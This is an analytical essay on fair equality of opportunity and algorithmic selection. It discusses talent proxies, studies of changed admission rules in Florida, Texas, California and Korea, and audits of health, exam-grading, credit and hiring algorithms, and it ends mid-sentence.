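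Later careers are just as hard to interpret. Ivy-Plus students from richer families are more likely to earn very high incomes, but they are also more likely to choose finance, consulting or technology over teaching, health care or government. They are no more likely than other Ivy-Plus students to attend an elite graduate school or work for a prestigious firm. An algorithm trained to predict income would count a preference for well-paid work, which is more common among the rich, as greater potential.

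Even a perfect measure of present ambition would reflect the effects of upbringing. Rawls conceded, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a family's internal life and culture influence a child's motivation "perhaps as much as anything else". The study of inventors supports him, since the effect of growing up near inventors in one's own field looks more like a change in aspirations than in ability. Expected rewards probably matter too. Celis and colleagues model how lower expectations could reduce effort, but they assume this response rather than measure it.

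Selecting people by their present ambition therefore satisfies Rawls's condition only if ambition means the willingness a person has now. No existing record shows how willing people would have been with a different upbringing, and a survey could not reveal it, because they do not know it themselves.

### Whether talent can be separated from environment

Nobody can observe talent, and Fishkin argues in *Bottlenecks* (2014) that it does not even exist as a quantity separate from circumstances. People develop through continuous interaction with their surroundings. For example, a child who talks early gets more conversation from adults, which improves her speech, which affects how her teachers treat her. Fishkin argues that no one can divide the resulting ability, at any stage, into a part due to nature and a part due to circumstances.

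An invented example shows why this is a problem for fair equality of opportunity. Carla and Dev can each learn mathematics by drill or by working on open-ended problems, and the numbers are the levels of ability they would reach with each method.

| | Taught by drill | Taught through open-ended problems |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | 8 | 5 |
| Dev | 6 | 7 |

Carla is better at mathematics if both learn by drill, and Dev is better if both work on open-ended problems. It makes no sense to ask which of them has more talent for mathematics without specifying how they are taught. Yet Rawls's condition presupposes an answer, because it compares people with the *same* talent.

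Ranking people within their own group does not avoid the problem. If schools for the poor use drill and schools for the rich use open-ended problems, a child like Carla will rank near the top of the poor group but near the bottom of the rich one. Background has changed the order within the groups, which violates one of the conditions under which Roemer's method recovers talent.

Rawls partly anticipated the objection. Hertweck and colleagues quote him as saying that native endowments are "merely potential" until social conditions develop them, rather than fixed assets with a constant capacity. Choosing an earlier starting point does not help much. Hertweck and colleagues place innate potential at conception instead of birth because social influences already affect the fetus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of pregnant women who cannot afford adequate food, whose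 class may affect even what looks like native talent in their newborns.

A defender of fair equality can accept much of this. Suppose that rich and poor families have the same mix of children like Carla and children like Dev. Both groups would then have the same spread of results if they went through the same schools, whichever schools those were. A large gap between rich and poor is therefore still evidence of unequal conditions, even if nobody can say how talented any one child is. This argument supports a claim about groups, although Rawls's condition is about individuals.

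The defender can also reply that many disadvantages do not much change how individuals rank against each other. Hunger weakens nearly everyone, and nearly everyone learns less mathematics from a teacher who does not know the subject. Where conditions are plainly better or worse for almost everyone, it makes reasonable sense to say that a bad school held back a talented child. Fishkin's objection is strongest where different environments suit different people, as with Carla and Dev. In those cases, his remedy of opening more routes to success seems more suitable than a better measure of talent.

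Approximate measures and partial corrections can still narrow gaps between groups. In the earlier example of 2,000 applicants, even the uneven proxy for talent left a smaller gap than perfect prediction of qualification did. Suppose a college has good reason to believe that growing up poor lowers the SAT scores of equally talented students by 50 to 150 points on average. Adding 50 points to poor applicants' scores would reduce the average disadvantage without risk of reversing it. The studies of differential prediction cannot supply such a range because they do not measure the total effect of disadvantage. Evidence that changing children's conditions raises their scores could help establish the lower end.

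But a proxy is useful only if it is less contaminated than the measure it replaces. Deming fears that colleges that drop the SAT will rely more on essays and extracurricular activities, which he thinks are even more closely related to wealth. The non-academic ratings at Ivy-Plus colleges support that concern. The table compares the available proxies on this basis.

| Proxy | Strength | Known contamination | What remains unknown |
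|---|---|---|---|
| SAT and ACT scores | Good for first-year grades and early careers at highly selective US colleges; weaker than school grades for graduation among Chicago pupils | Scores rise steeply with family income; the SAT slightly over-predicts grades for students with less educated parents and under-predicts them for women | How far the scores understate the talent of poor students |
| School grades | Good for graduation in broad populations; poor at Ivy-Plus colleges unless one compares pupils from the same school | Grading standards differ between schools; US grades over-predict for students with less educated parents, while English exam results often under-predict for state pupils | How much of a grade reflects effort and how much reflects the school |
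| Test scores from early childhood | Moderate; third-grade mathematics scores predict who becomes an inventor | A large income gap exists by the start of kindergarten | How much of the early gap comes from conditions before and after birth |
| Genetic indices for schooling | Weak; about a tenth of the variation among people of European ancestry | The indices partly reflect the homes parents provide, and predict poorly in other populations | What they would predict in a society with equal conditions |
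| Non-academic ratings | No link with the measured forms of career success among Ivy-Plus applicants | Much higher for rich applicants and private-school pupils with the same test scores | Whether they capture ambition at all |
| Decisions to apply, and career choices | Direct evidence of what people pursue, but not of how hard they would work | Family income, local role models and expected rewards affect them | What people would have wanted with a different upbringing |

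## Field studies of changed selection rules in schools and universities

Schools and universities sometimes change the evidence they use to select people, or the rule they apply to it. Researchers can then compare who gets in under the old and new rules, and follow the people who gained or lost a place. They still cannot observe talent, but they can find capable people whom the old rule missed, which they cannot do by studying only people already selected.

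### Testing every pupil for gifted classes

Florida law requires an IQ of at least 130 for gifted classes, or 116 for English learners and low-income pupils who qualify for free or reduced-price school lunches. Until 2005, one large district (Broward County, according to the research funder, the Institute of Education Sciences) relied on parents and teachers to refer pupils for an IQ test. Black and Hispanic children made up 60% of the district's third-graders but only 28% of those in gifted classes.

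In spring 2005 the district began giving every second-grader a non-verbal reasoning test that takes less than an hour. Pupils who scored high enough qualified for a full IQ test, and the IQ thresholds stayed the same. *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students* (Card and Giuliano, 2016) compared the last two year groups before the change with the first two after it. "Disadvantaged" in the table means eligible for the lower threshold.

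| Share of third-graders | Disadvantaged, before | Disadvantaged, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had an IQ test | 13% | 24% | 18% | 23% |
| Had an IQ above their threshold | 1.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| Classified as gifted | 1.4% | 4.3% | 5.1% | 6.6% |

Some of this rise might have happened anyway. After adjusting for the existing trend, Card and Giuliano estimate that screening raised the odds of a gifted place by 174% for disadvantaged pupils and by 11% for the others, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. There was almost no change at similar schools elsewhere in Florida over the same years. When the district suspended the screening in 2010 for lack of money, the share of gifted third-graders fell back to its old level within a year.

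The table also allows a rough estimate of how many qualified pupils the referrals had found. If equally many pupils could have reached the threshold in both periods, the old system found at most 30% of the qualified disadvantaged pupils (1.9 out of 6.4) and 71% of the qualified others. These percentages are true positive rates, and such a gap between them violates even formal equality of opportunity.

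The disadvantaged pupils whom screening added had the same average IQ, about 124, as those whom adults would have referred anyway. A fifth of the added pupils scored 130 or more, enough to qualify without the lower threshold. Their scores on the state's achievement tests were lower, so parents and teachers had probably been looking for high achievement and missing ability that those tests did not show.

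Screening did not remove adult discretion. Parents could still pay for a private IQ test and skip the queue, and the opinions of parents and teachers still counted in the final decision. Even after the change, only about two thirds of the disadvantaged pupils above their threshold became "gifted", compared with 86% of the others. (This is approximate, because some pupils' status changed between the test and the count.)

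The lower threshold is the more substantive part of the policy, since it in effect adds 14 points to a disadvantaged pupil's score. The study does not show that 14 is the right number. In *How a Gifted Program Impacts Disadvantaged Students*, Card, Chyn and Giuliano (2026) examined whether the pupils admitted under this threshold benefit. They followed about 3,500 disadvantaged pupils with IQs close to 116 and compared those just above the threshold with those just below. They excluded scores from 114 to 116, which bunched suspiciously around the cut-off.

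Among boys, 74% of those in the gifted programme finished high school on time and entered college within a year, compared with 46% of those who narrowly missed it. For girls the figures were 79% and 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The programme had no clear effect on later test scores for either group. It mainly changed what the boys did at school. They took twice as many advanced courses and got better grades in mathematics. Of the boys in the programme, 92% said that staff had helped them choose challenging courses, compared with 48% of those outside it.

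Card and colleagues also divided the pupils by how strongly they had agreed, in third grade, that they enjoyed learning at their school.

| Finished school on time and entered college | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Boys, low enjoyment | 10% | 71% |
| Girls, low enjoyment | 53% | 80% |
| Boys, high enjoyment | 65% | 81% |
| Girls, high enjoyment | 75% | 86% |

Each row covers only a fraction of the 3,500 pupils, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Still, the pattern suggests a risk in selecting on ambition as well as talent. An eight-year-old who dislikes school appears to lack ambition, and a rule that demanded enthusiasm would have turned away the boys who gained most. The district had relaxed its motivation requirements for bright underachievers. The boys' willingness to work seems to have depended a good deal on what their schools offered them.

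### Rank within one's own high school

Texas changed its admissions rule rather than the admissions test. The University of Texas at Austin, the state's most selective public university, used to compare applicants statewide, mainly on class rank and SAT or ACT scores. It also gave preference to under-represented minorities until a court banned this in 1996. From 1998, state law guaranteed everyone in the top 10% of their high school class a place at any public university in Texas. Such "percent plans" resemble Roemer's ranking within groups, with the high school as the group.

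Black, Denning and Rothstein (2020), in *Winners and Losers?*, studied the students who gained access and those who lost it. The state had no records of class rank from before the law, so they estimated students' ranks with a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. They then formed two groups. The "Pulled In" were likely to be in the top tenth at schools that had sent few students to Austin. The "Pushed Out" were good students, probably below the top tenth, at schools that had sent many. For each group, they measured how outcomes changed after the law and subtracted the change among students whom the law hardly affected.

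| Effect of the law, in percentage points | Pulled In | Pushed Out |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled at Austin | +5.3 | −3.7 |
| Enrolled at any four-year public university in Texas | +6.6 | −0.6 |
| Graduated from Austin | +3.9 | −2.1 |
| Graduated from any public university in Texas | +3.7 | −0.1 |

Dividing the change in Austin graduates by the change in Austin enrolments gives a graduation rate for the students whose enrolment changed. The rate is about 74% for the Pulled In, who gained a place, and 57% for the Pushed Out, who lost one. The first figure is almost the same as the university's average. The Pulled In also scored higher on the state's tests. By these measures, the new rule chose better-qualified students, so the old system had fallen short of formal as well as substantive equality.

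The evidence on earnings is weaker. Nine to eleven years after high school, the Pulled In earned about 5.5% more by one measure, but two other measures showed no significant gain, and after thirteen to fifteen years the effect had disappeared. The Pushed Out showed no loss at either point. Black and colleagues suggest, but cannot prove, that students from better-off schools have other support and depend less on their college.

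They also cannot separate the effect of the rule from the effect of announcing it. Every high school had to post a sign explaining the guarantee, and every qualifying family received a letter. Students admitted under the rule made up 41% of Austin's Texan freshmen in 1998 and 70% in 2003, although the rule had not changed. More qualifying students had learned that they would get in, and applied.

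Among the students most likely to be in the top tenth at the schools that had sent the fewest people to Austin, the share who enrolled there rose from under 1% to nearly 8%, so most still did not go. The Hechinger Report describes an analysis of 20 years of data that found the plan did little for schools without a tradition of sending students to the state's top universities. The two findings are compatible because the share could grow several times over and still be small.

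As in Roemer's method, broad groups hide differences among their members. Black and colleagues note that the top students in Texas high schools are whiter and richer than their schoolmates. People can also change groups. Black and colleagues cite an estimate that about 211 students in each year group moved to less competitive high schools to get into the top tenth.

California's version, which ran from 2001 to 2011, guaranteed a place on at least one University of California campus to the top 4% of each high school class by grades. Four fairly selective campuses (San Diego, Davis, Irvine and Santa Barbara) gave these students a large advantage in admission. *What is the value of a UC degree for disadvantaged students?* (Bleemer, 2022) compared applicants just above and just below their school's threshold, whose grades were nearly identical. Among those from the lower-scoring half of high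 schools, qualifying raised the share who enrolled at one of the four campuses from 32% to 43%.

The students who moved because of the rule scored about 150 points lower on the SAT than their new classmates. Yet enrolling made them 18 percentage points more likely to graduate within five years, and at 28 or 29 they earned about $20,000 a year more than they would have otherwise. According to *Top Percent Policies and the Return to Postsecondary Selectivity* (2024), a later paper on the same plan, they also got better college grades than expected and seem to have gained more from a selective campus than students with higher test scores did.

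Mountjoy, however, studied applicants near the minimum test scores for admission and found smaller earnings gains for those from low-income families, who completed fewer degrees and chose less lucrative subjects. The Californian students were at the top of their classes, which may explain the difference.

The plan did little to change who attends the university overall. Each year it brought roughly 600 students to the four campuses, about 420 of them from families with below-median incomes. But many of the students they displaced were poor too, so the net gain in lower-income students was only about 100. Bleemer's simulations suggest that extending the same advantage to the top 9% would have raised this gain to about 350. In the simulations, ranking pupils within each school by SAT score instead of grades halved the effect on minority enrolment, so the choice of measure still matters when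 applicants are ranked within groups.

In 2012 the university nominally extended the plan to the top 9%. It also stopped telling pupils before they applied that they qualified, and only its least selective campus still gave qualifying pupils an advantage. *Affirmative Action and Its Race-Neutral Alternatives* (Bleemer, 2023) found no measurable effect on enrolment.

### Letting applicants withhold their test scores

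During the covid-19 pandemic, most American colleges made the SAT and ACT optional, partly because of a lack of test sittings. Many people also hoped the change would help disadvantaged applicants. In early 2024, Dartmouth College announced that it would require scores again, after its own researchers found that the test-optional policy was hurting some of these applicants.

Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025), in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, compared years in which Dartmouth required test scores with years in which it did not. They found that high-achieving applicants from less advantaged backgrounds disclosed their scores too rarely. Disclosure raised such an applicant's estimated chance of admission from 2.9% to 10.2%. For high achievers whose parents had not been to college, it multiplied the estimated chance by 2.4.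 These estimates are not experimental, so other strengths of the applicants who disclosed may explain part of the difference.

A hypothetical pupil scores 1400 at a school where most people score about 1000. After reading that a typical student at the college has 1500, the pupil mistakenly withholds the score. According to Sacerdote and colleagues, elite colleges interpret scores in the light of an applicant's background much more than people realise. A 1400 from that school would have impressed this college, but without the score it cannot tell the pupil from classmates with the same grades. Every applicant can choose whether to submit a score, but the choice is more useful to families who know how admissions officers interpret scores.

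Other applicants benefit from withholding test scores. *Test-Optional College Admissions* (2025), which used data from the largest American application platform for 2018 to 2021, found that elite colleges enrolled more students with high grades and low scores, especially first-generation and lower-income students. The EDU Ledger reports that application rates to the most selective colleges fell among the students the policy was meant to attract, so more applications do not explain the increase. Bennett studied colleges that dropped the test requirement before the pandemic and found increases in minority students and in recipients of Pell Grants, the federal grants for students from low-income families.

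Bringing back admissions tests may shift places away from Black and Hispanic applicants. An analysis of enrolment from 2010 to 2024 by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, suggests that test requirements have this effect, but top colleges reinstated the tests too recently for the data to show the results.

These findings are consistent with each other if optional testing helps some disadvantaged applicants and harms others. A college could enrol more poor students while rejecting some of the best-prepared poor applicants. Many of these studies count poor students, which cannot reveal this. Students with high grades and low scores did well in California, so admitting them may not be a mistake. But those campuses were less selective, and at Ivy-Plus colleges school grades are a weak predictor of how applicants will perform.

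### A Korean proposal to add places

Percent plans and test policies share out a fixed number of places, so someone has to lose. Lee (2025), in *A Mechanism-Based Planning Framework for Equitable and Merit-Preserving University Admissions*, proposes to avoid this with an "Adaptive Merit Framework". The university first fills its regular places by raw score, and the score of the last person admitted becomes the threshold *T*. It then corrects the scores of applicants from the poorer half of the population. If *M* is an applicant's raw score and *S* the family's socioeconomic rank in the country, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, the corrected score is

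$$M^* = M + \alpha\,(0.5 - S).$$

Anyone whose corrected score reaches *T* gets an additional place. Policymakers choose *α*, which sets the size of the correction.

No university has tried this. Lee simulated it with the 2022 PISA mathematics scores of 6,377 Korean 15-year-olds, treating the top 10% as regular admissions. That gave 638 regular places and a threshold of about 667 points. With *α* at 5, 10 and 15, the rule added 4, 6 and 9 students, respectively.

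The numbers are small partly because the corrections are small and partly, Lee argues, because high achievers from poor families are rare. With *α* = 15, a student at the 16th percentile of family status, about one standard deviation below the middle, gets 5 extra points. According to Lee, a difference of that size in family status is associated with a gap of several dozen points. If poor and rich children are equally talented, the rule leaves most of the disadvantage in place.

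A larger *α* would require many more places. Suppose that 80 of 100 regular places go to the richer half of the population and 20 to the poorer half, and that talent is equally common in both. To equalise the two halves' chances without displacing anyone, the university would have to add 60 places for the poorer half. Lee does not claim to equalise opportunity fully, and describes the framework as a middle ground between formal equality and equal outcomes. The framework does depart from strict selection on scores, since an applicant from the poorest tenth can get in with 662 points while a rich applicant with 665 is rejected.

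Measuring each family's status avoids one weakness of the percent plans, which cannot distinguish rich and poor pupils at the same school. Korea has had trouble with regional categories too. Lee reports that Seoul National University created an admission track to promote regional balance, but the share of its students from high schools in the Seoul area grew from 51.6% in 2020 to 61.5% in 2024. Students from this track did graduate with slightly better grades than regular students. However, the university may use family data only if applicants opt in, and, as at Dartmouth, some of those who would gain most might not realise that they would benefit.

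### What an algorithm could take from these rules

None of the institutions used machine learning to make these selections, but several of their problems would also affect an algorithm. Suppose the Florida district had trained an algorithm in 2004 to predict giftedness from its records. The IQ scores in those records came largely from pupils adults had chosen for testing. The algorithm might have learned to rank those pupils well, but no technical criterion computed from the same records could have shown that seven in ten qualified disadvantaged pupils were missing. The district could have discovered this without testing everyone, by testing a random sample of the pupils nobody had referred.

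A program trained on test-optional applications could also learn that people who withhold a score tend to have low ones, and mark down everyone who does so, including the disadvantaged pupil with a 1400. A designer can prevent this by collecting the score from every applicant, or by leaving it out for everyone, which loses whatever information it contains.

An algorithm can rank applicants within groups as easily as a registrar can, but the benefits of a public promise are harder to reproduce. Students in Texas could work out in advance whether the guarantee applied to them, which persuaded some to apply who otherwise would not have. A score that combines hundreds of features gives applicants no such assurance. An algorithm that gave the top students at poor high schools the same advantage under a secret rule might attract few applications from them.

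The Florida and California results also raise a question about the label. Most algorithms predict how well a person will do if selected. If *Y*₁ is a person's outcome with a place and *Y*₀ the outcome without one, they estimate the first of these quantities, while a school that wants to do the most good needs the second:

$$E[Y_1 \mid X=x] \qquad\text{and}\qquad E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid X=x].$$

In the gifted programme, girls who enjoyed school had the highest college-going rate, at 86%, but the programme raised their rate by only 11 percentage points. The rate for boys who did not enjoy school rose by 61 points, to 71%. *Top Percent Policies and the Return to Postsecondary Selectivity* (Bleemer, 2021) found a similar pattern among Californian applicants. The qualities that universities look for predicted later success well, but did not predict how much a person would gain from a more selective campus.

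Selecting by expected gain would have favoured the disaffected boys in Florida, but it is not the same as fair equality of opportunity, because two equally talented people may gain different amounts. Expected gain is also harder to learn from data, because ordinary records show each person's outcome either with selection or without it, but not both. An algorithm therefore needs cases in which similar people were treated differently for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as a narrowly missed threshold, a lottery or a change in the law.

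## Audits of algorithms in use: health care, exam grades, credit and hiring

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing care and appointments to patients with complex needs. The places are expensive, so health systems try to give them to the patients who would benefit most. Because this benefit is hard to estimate from ordinary records, they assume that patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and use algorithms to predict those needs. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

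### Medical spending as a proxy for illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that a widely used algorithm gave Black patients the same scores as considerably healthier white patients. Researchers usually have to test commercial algorithms from the outside, but Obermeyer and colleagues could see this algorithm's features, label and scores, as well as the patients' medical records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

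The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the cost of the patient's care in the following year. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so the score was roughly calibrated for spending, but it was not calibrated for illness. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure.

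The score could predict costs accurately and still mismeasure illness because the health system spends about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to appointments or take time off work, and that distrust and doctors' prejudices also contribute. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the preventive care they were offered than those assigned to a white doctor.

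Spending is therefore a strong but imperfect proxy for illness, since equally ill people produce different costs. To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues first simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm can know in advance, so it shows how large the problem was rather than what a better algorithm would achieve.

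The researchers trained new algorithms on the same kind of data, again without race, but with different labels. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The second algorithm was worse at finding expensive patients. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first.

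Doctors made the final decisions about most patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been selected at random, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted illness at each score had been selected.

A better proxy was available here partly because illness is much easier to measure than talent. A blood test can show how severe someone's diabetes is, regardless of how much the hospital has spent on them. The number of recorded conditions is less reliable, because people who seldom see a doctor may have conditions that were never diagnosed. But researchers can check these records against blood tests, and no comparable test exists for talent.

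Past disadvantage also affects health care decisions differently from exam grades and hiring. A woman whose diabetes is worse because she grew up poor needs more care, and an accurate measure of her present health will help her get it. But if growing up poor also lowered her exam marks, an accurate measure of her present knowledge will count against her. Correcting measurement bias was enough to direct care to the sickest patients, but it would not give equally talented people equal chances at a job.

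### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of covid-19. It asked Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to arrange grades without exams and to keep national results similar to those of earlier years. A-levels, which pupils usually take at 18, mattered most for university admission.

Teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved in each subject, and ranked their pupils. The grades were generous, and accepting them would have raised the share of A*s, the highest grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how their pupils would do on a good day. Ofqual therefore kept the rankings but replaced most of the grades with ones it calculated, using the method described in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project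 qualifications* (2020).

For each school, subject and grade, let *c* be the share of pupils in recent years who achieved that grade or better. Let *p* be the share that one would have expected from those pupils' earlier exam results, given how pupils with similar results did nationally, and let *q* be the same expectation for the 2020 pupils. The predicted share for 2020 was

$$P = c + r\,(q-p),$$

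where *r* is the share of pupils whose earlier results were on record (in the past or present group, whichever was lower). In Ofqual's own example, 42.7% of a school's past pupils had achieved a B or better. The expected share was 38.3% for them and 43.7% for the 2020 pupils, and *r* was 0.89. The prediction was therefore 42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4, or about 47.5%. The school had 35 pupils in the subject, so the 17 whom the teachers had ranked highest got at least a B. A final step adjusted the grade boundaries nationally.

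A pupil's own work affected the result only through the teachers' ranking. Suppose nobody at a school had achieved an A* in chemistry in recent years, and this year's class had earlier results similar to those of previous classes. Then *c* is 0 and *q* − *p* is about 0, so the calculation awards no A*s, however good the best pupil is.

This amounts to statistical discrimination by school. Suppose one school has about ten pupils a year who would earn an A, and another has one every three years. The calculation gives the first school ten As and the second none. The true positive rates are therefore very unequal, because nearly all the deserving pupils at the first school get their A and those at the second never do. A qualified pupil loses out because of what others at the same school achieved, which violates even formal equality of opportunity.

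Roemer's method ranks people within groups, which removes the differences between groups. Ofqual's calculation did almost the reverse, because it converted each rank into a grade using the school's past results and so restored those differences.

The calculation lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers submitted, mostly by one grade, and raised 2.2%. Results still improved slightly on 2019, but more at some kinds of school than at others.

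| Type of school | A or A* in 2019 | A or A* in 2020 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy (state-funded, run independently of local councils) | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Ofqual thought the differences between types of school reflected those in a typical year. Class size probably explains much of the private schools' gain. Private schools often have small classes, while sixth-form colleges tend to have large ones. No statistical model can reliably predict the grades of a very small group, so Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' generous grades where a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject.

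Ofqual also compared the pattern of results with those of 2018 and 2019 to test whether the process had disadvantaged any social group, and found no evidence of bias. Among pupils from the poorest third of neighbourhoods, 20.0% of grades were A or A* in 2019 and 21.0% in 2020. Among those from the richest third, the figures were 27.6% and 28.3%. The calculation had not widened the gap, but the test treated the existing gap as correct, so an algorithm that reproduced every effect of unequal schooling would pass. Group averages can also hide errors in individual grades, for instance if some poor pupils get undeserved As while others lose As they would have earned.

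Ofqual had tested the calculation on the 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it came within one grade of the actual result for more than 90% of pupils. But Ofqual assumed in this test that teachers would rank their pupils correctly, and a difference of one grade can decide whether a pupil gets a university place.

Pupils received their results on 13 August. According to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*, Ofqual published guidance on appeals but quickly withdrew it on 15 August. Two days later Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, apologised for the "real anguish" the grades had caused. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (2020), he announced that every pupil would get the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade.

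The teachers' grades were a better proxy in one respect, because teachers could recognise an outstanding pupil at a school with a poor record. But some schools graded more optimistically than others, and Ofqual cites research suggesting that teachers may underestimate high-achieving pupils from disadvantaged backgrounds. Both methods aimed only to predict exam results, so neither corrected for unequal schooling.

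### Credit scores and the price of each criterion

Lenders have used algorithms for much longer than schools or hospitals. In their 2016 paper, Hardt and colleagues also tested three of the group criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The scores ran from 300 to 850. The label was whether a person fell at least 90 days behind on any debt within about the next two years.

They imagined a lender that profits from borrowers who have at least an 82% chance of avoiding such a default. Across all groups combined, this corresponds to a score of about 620, a common cut-off for loans on the best terms. They calculated the most profitable thresholds for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white applicants under each fairness criterion.

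| Lending rule | How it sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Separately for each group, where 82% avoid default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | Separately, so that equal shares of non-defaulters qualify | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Two per group, with a lottery for scores between them | 80.2% |
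| Demographic parity | Separately, so that equal shares of each group qualify | 69.8% |

Under the first two rules, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not. Demographic parity reversed the gap. Requiring equal true positive rates removed it, for less than a quarter of the cost of demographic parity.

Equalised odds cost the lender more because the scores predicted defaults less accurately for minorities than for white people. To equalise both kinds of error, the lender has to ignore some of what it knows about white applicants, so that its decisions are only as accurate for every group as for the group whose scores are least informative. Hardt and colleagues saw an advantage in reducing the lender's profits this way, because it gives the lender a reason to collect better data. Under the race-blind rule, the harm from inaccurate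 scores falls on the reliable borrowers they misclassify, who cannot improve the scores.

These calculations modeled an imaginary lender and used default on any account as the label, which is much more common than default on a particular new loan. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a bank would lose today. The ranking of the rules is more informative, though it also depends on how the groups' scores and default rates differ.

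Equal true positive rates bring lending closer to formal equality, because people who would repay have the same chance of a loan across groups. Kusner and colleagues showed with their bank example that equal rates do not correct for the reasons some people cannot repay, such as discrimination by employers.

Hardt and colleagues proved that different causes can produce identical statistics, so the statistics also cannot show whether a score uses group membership. The proof compares two cases with the same statistics. In the first, the most accurate score combines a person's financial record with something that reveals their group, such as the language they speak at home, so two people with identical records can get different scores. In the second, one group is poorer, but wealth alone determines the chance of repayment, so the most accurate score uses only wealth.

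Equalised odds requires the same correction in both cases. In the first, the correction removes the penalty for belonging to the group that repays less often. In the second, it gives members of the poorer group extra points, so they qualify with less wealth than others need. Someone committed only to formal equality would welcome the first correction and probably object to the second, but could not tell from the statistics which one a lender had made.

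### How American lenders test for discrimination

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how American lenders test their algorithms. Two legal doctrines shape this testing. "Disparate treatment" means deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. "Disparate impact" means using a practice that disadvantages a protected group without a good business reason.

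To avoid disparate treatment, lenders check each feature before they use it. Some lenders sort features into three lists: green for those with a clear connection to creditworthiness, yellow for those that need further analysis, and red for those that are forbidden. Lenders also look for features closely correlated with race or sex.

Tests for disparate impact usually compare acceptance rates or average scores between groups, so they are closest to demographic parity. Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally do not have applicants' self-reported race and estimate it from surnames and addresses. At one institution, staff compare a model's predicted default rates for each group with the group's past rates, and regard the model as low-risk if it does not widen the gap between groups. Like Ofqual's test, this uses past inequality as the standard.

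If a model shows a disparate impact, many lenders look for one that performs about as well with a smaller disparity. The most common method is to remove one feature at a time and retrain the model. A few firms build thousands of alternatives and choose the fairest of those whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best. One engineer called removing features one at a time "old school" and said it no longer works. When a model has hundreds of related features, the remaining ones can easily make up for the one removed.

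Much depends on how much accuracy a firm will give up, and several interviewees described firms that would accept no loss. One specialist thought this inconsistent, because the same firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it for other reasons. Executives make the final decision and may keep the original model if they accept the legal risk.

Many firms do not let the developers of a model see data on race or sex. The people who test the model for bias may tell the developers that it failed without explaining how, so the developers have to guess what to change. One institution gives its developers an automatic tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can use it, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out the demographic information.

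The group thresholds of Hardt and colleagues are far from ordinary lending practice. A lender that searches for a less discriminatory model may remove a feature that adds little accuracy but widens the gap between groups, which can correct some measurement bias. But if a feature predicts repayment, the lender can usually defend it as a business need, even when it reflects unequal schooling or pay. Such testing makes it easier for people who can repay to get a loan, but it does not address unequal chances of becoming able to repay.

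Regular government inspections seem to matter more than lawsuits. Financial regulators can examine a lender without waiting for a complaint, and a lawyer at one institution told Black, Bogen and colleagues that without the legal risk the institution "wouldn't even do this review". But another lawyer said their bank often did not test conventional models at all, because it was confident it could justify them as common practice. The interviews cannot show how common each practice is, because they did not include smaller institutions and people may have described their own work too favourably.

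### Hiring and matched CVs

Lending decisions can also affect who gets a job. Jain and colleagues mention that employers use credit scores to select staff, a controversial practice they adopted because the scores correlate with job performance. Someone whom one employer unfairly rejects may fall behind on debts and then look like a worse candidate to the next employer.

Hiring software is harder to audit than credit scores, because outsiders seldom know how the people it rejected would have performed. Auditors therefore often compare the results of matched applications, which are identical except for names that suggest different races or sexes. Any systematic difference in the results must come from the names. The method suits language models that screen applicants, since a model can score thousands of such pairs quickly and cheaply.

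Such a difference is good evidence that the software violates formal equality, at least when it favours people who are already advantaged. (As Castro and colleagues argued about aptitude tests, an adjustment in favour of a disadvantaged group can sometimes correct an error in measurement.) But the absence of a difference shows very little about fair equality of opportunity. With *X* for the content of the CV, *A* for background, *T* for talent and ambition and *D* for the decision, a person's chance of an interview is

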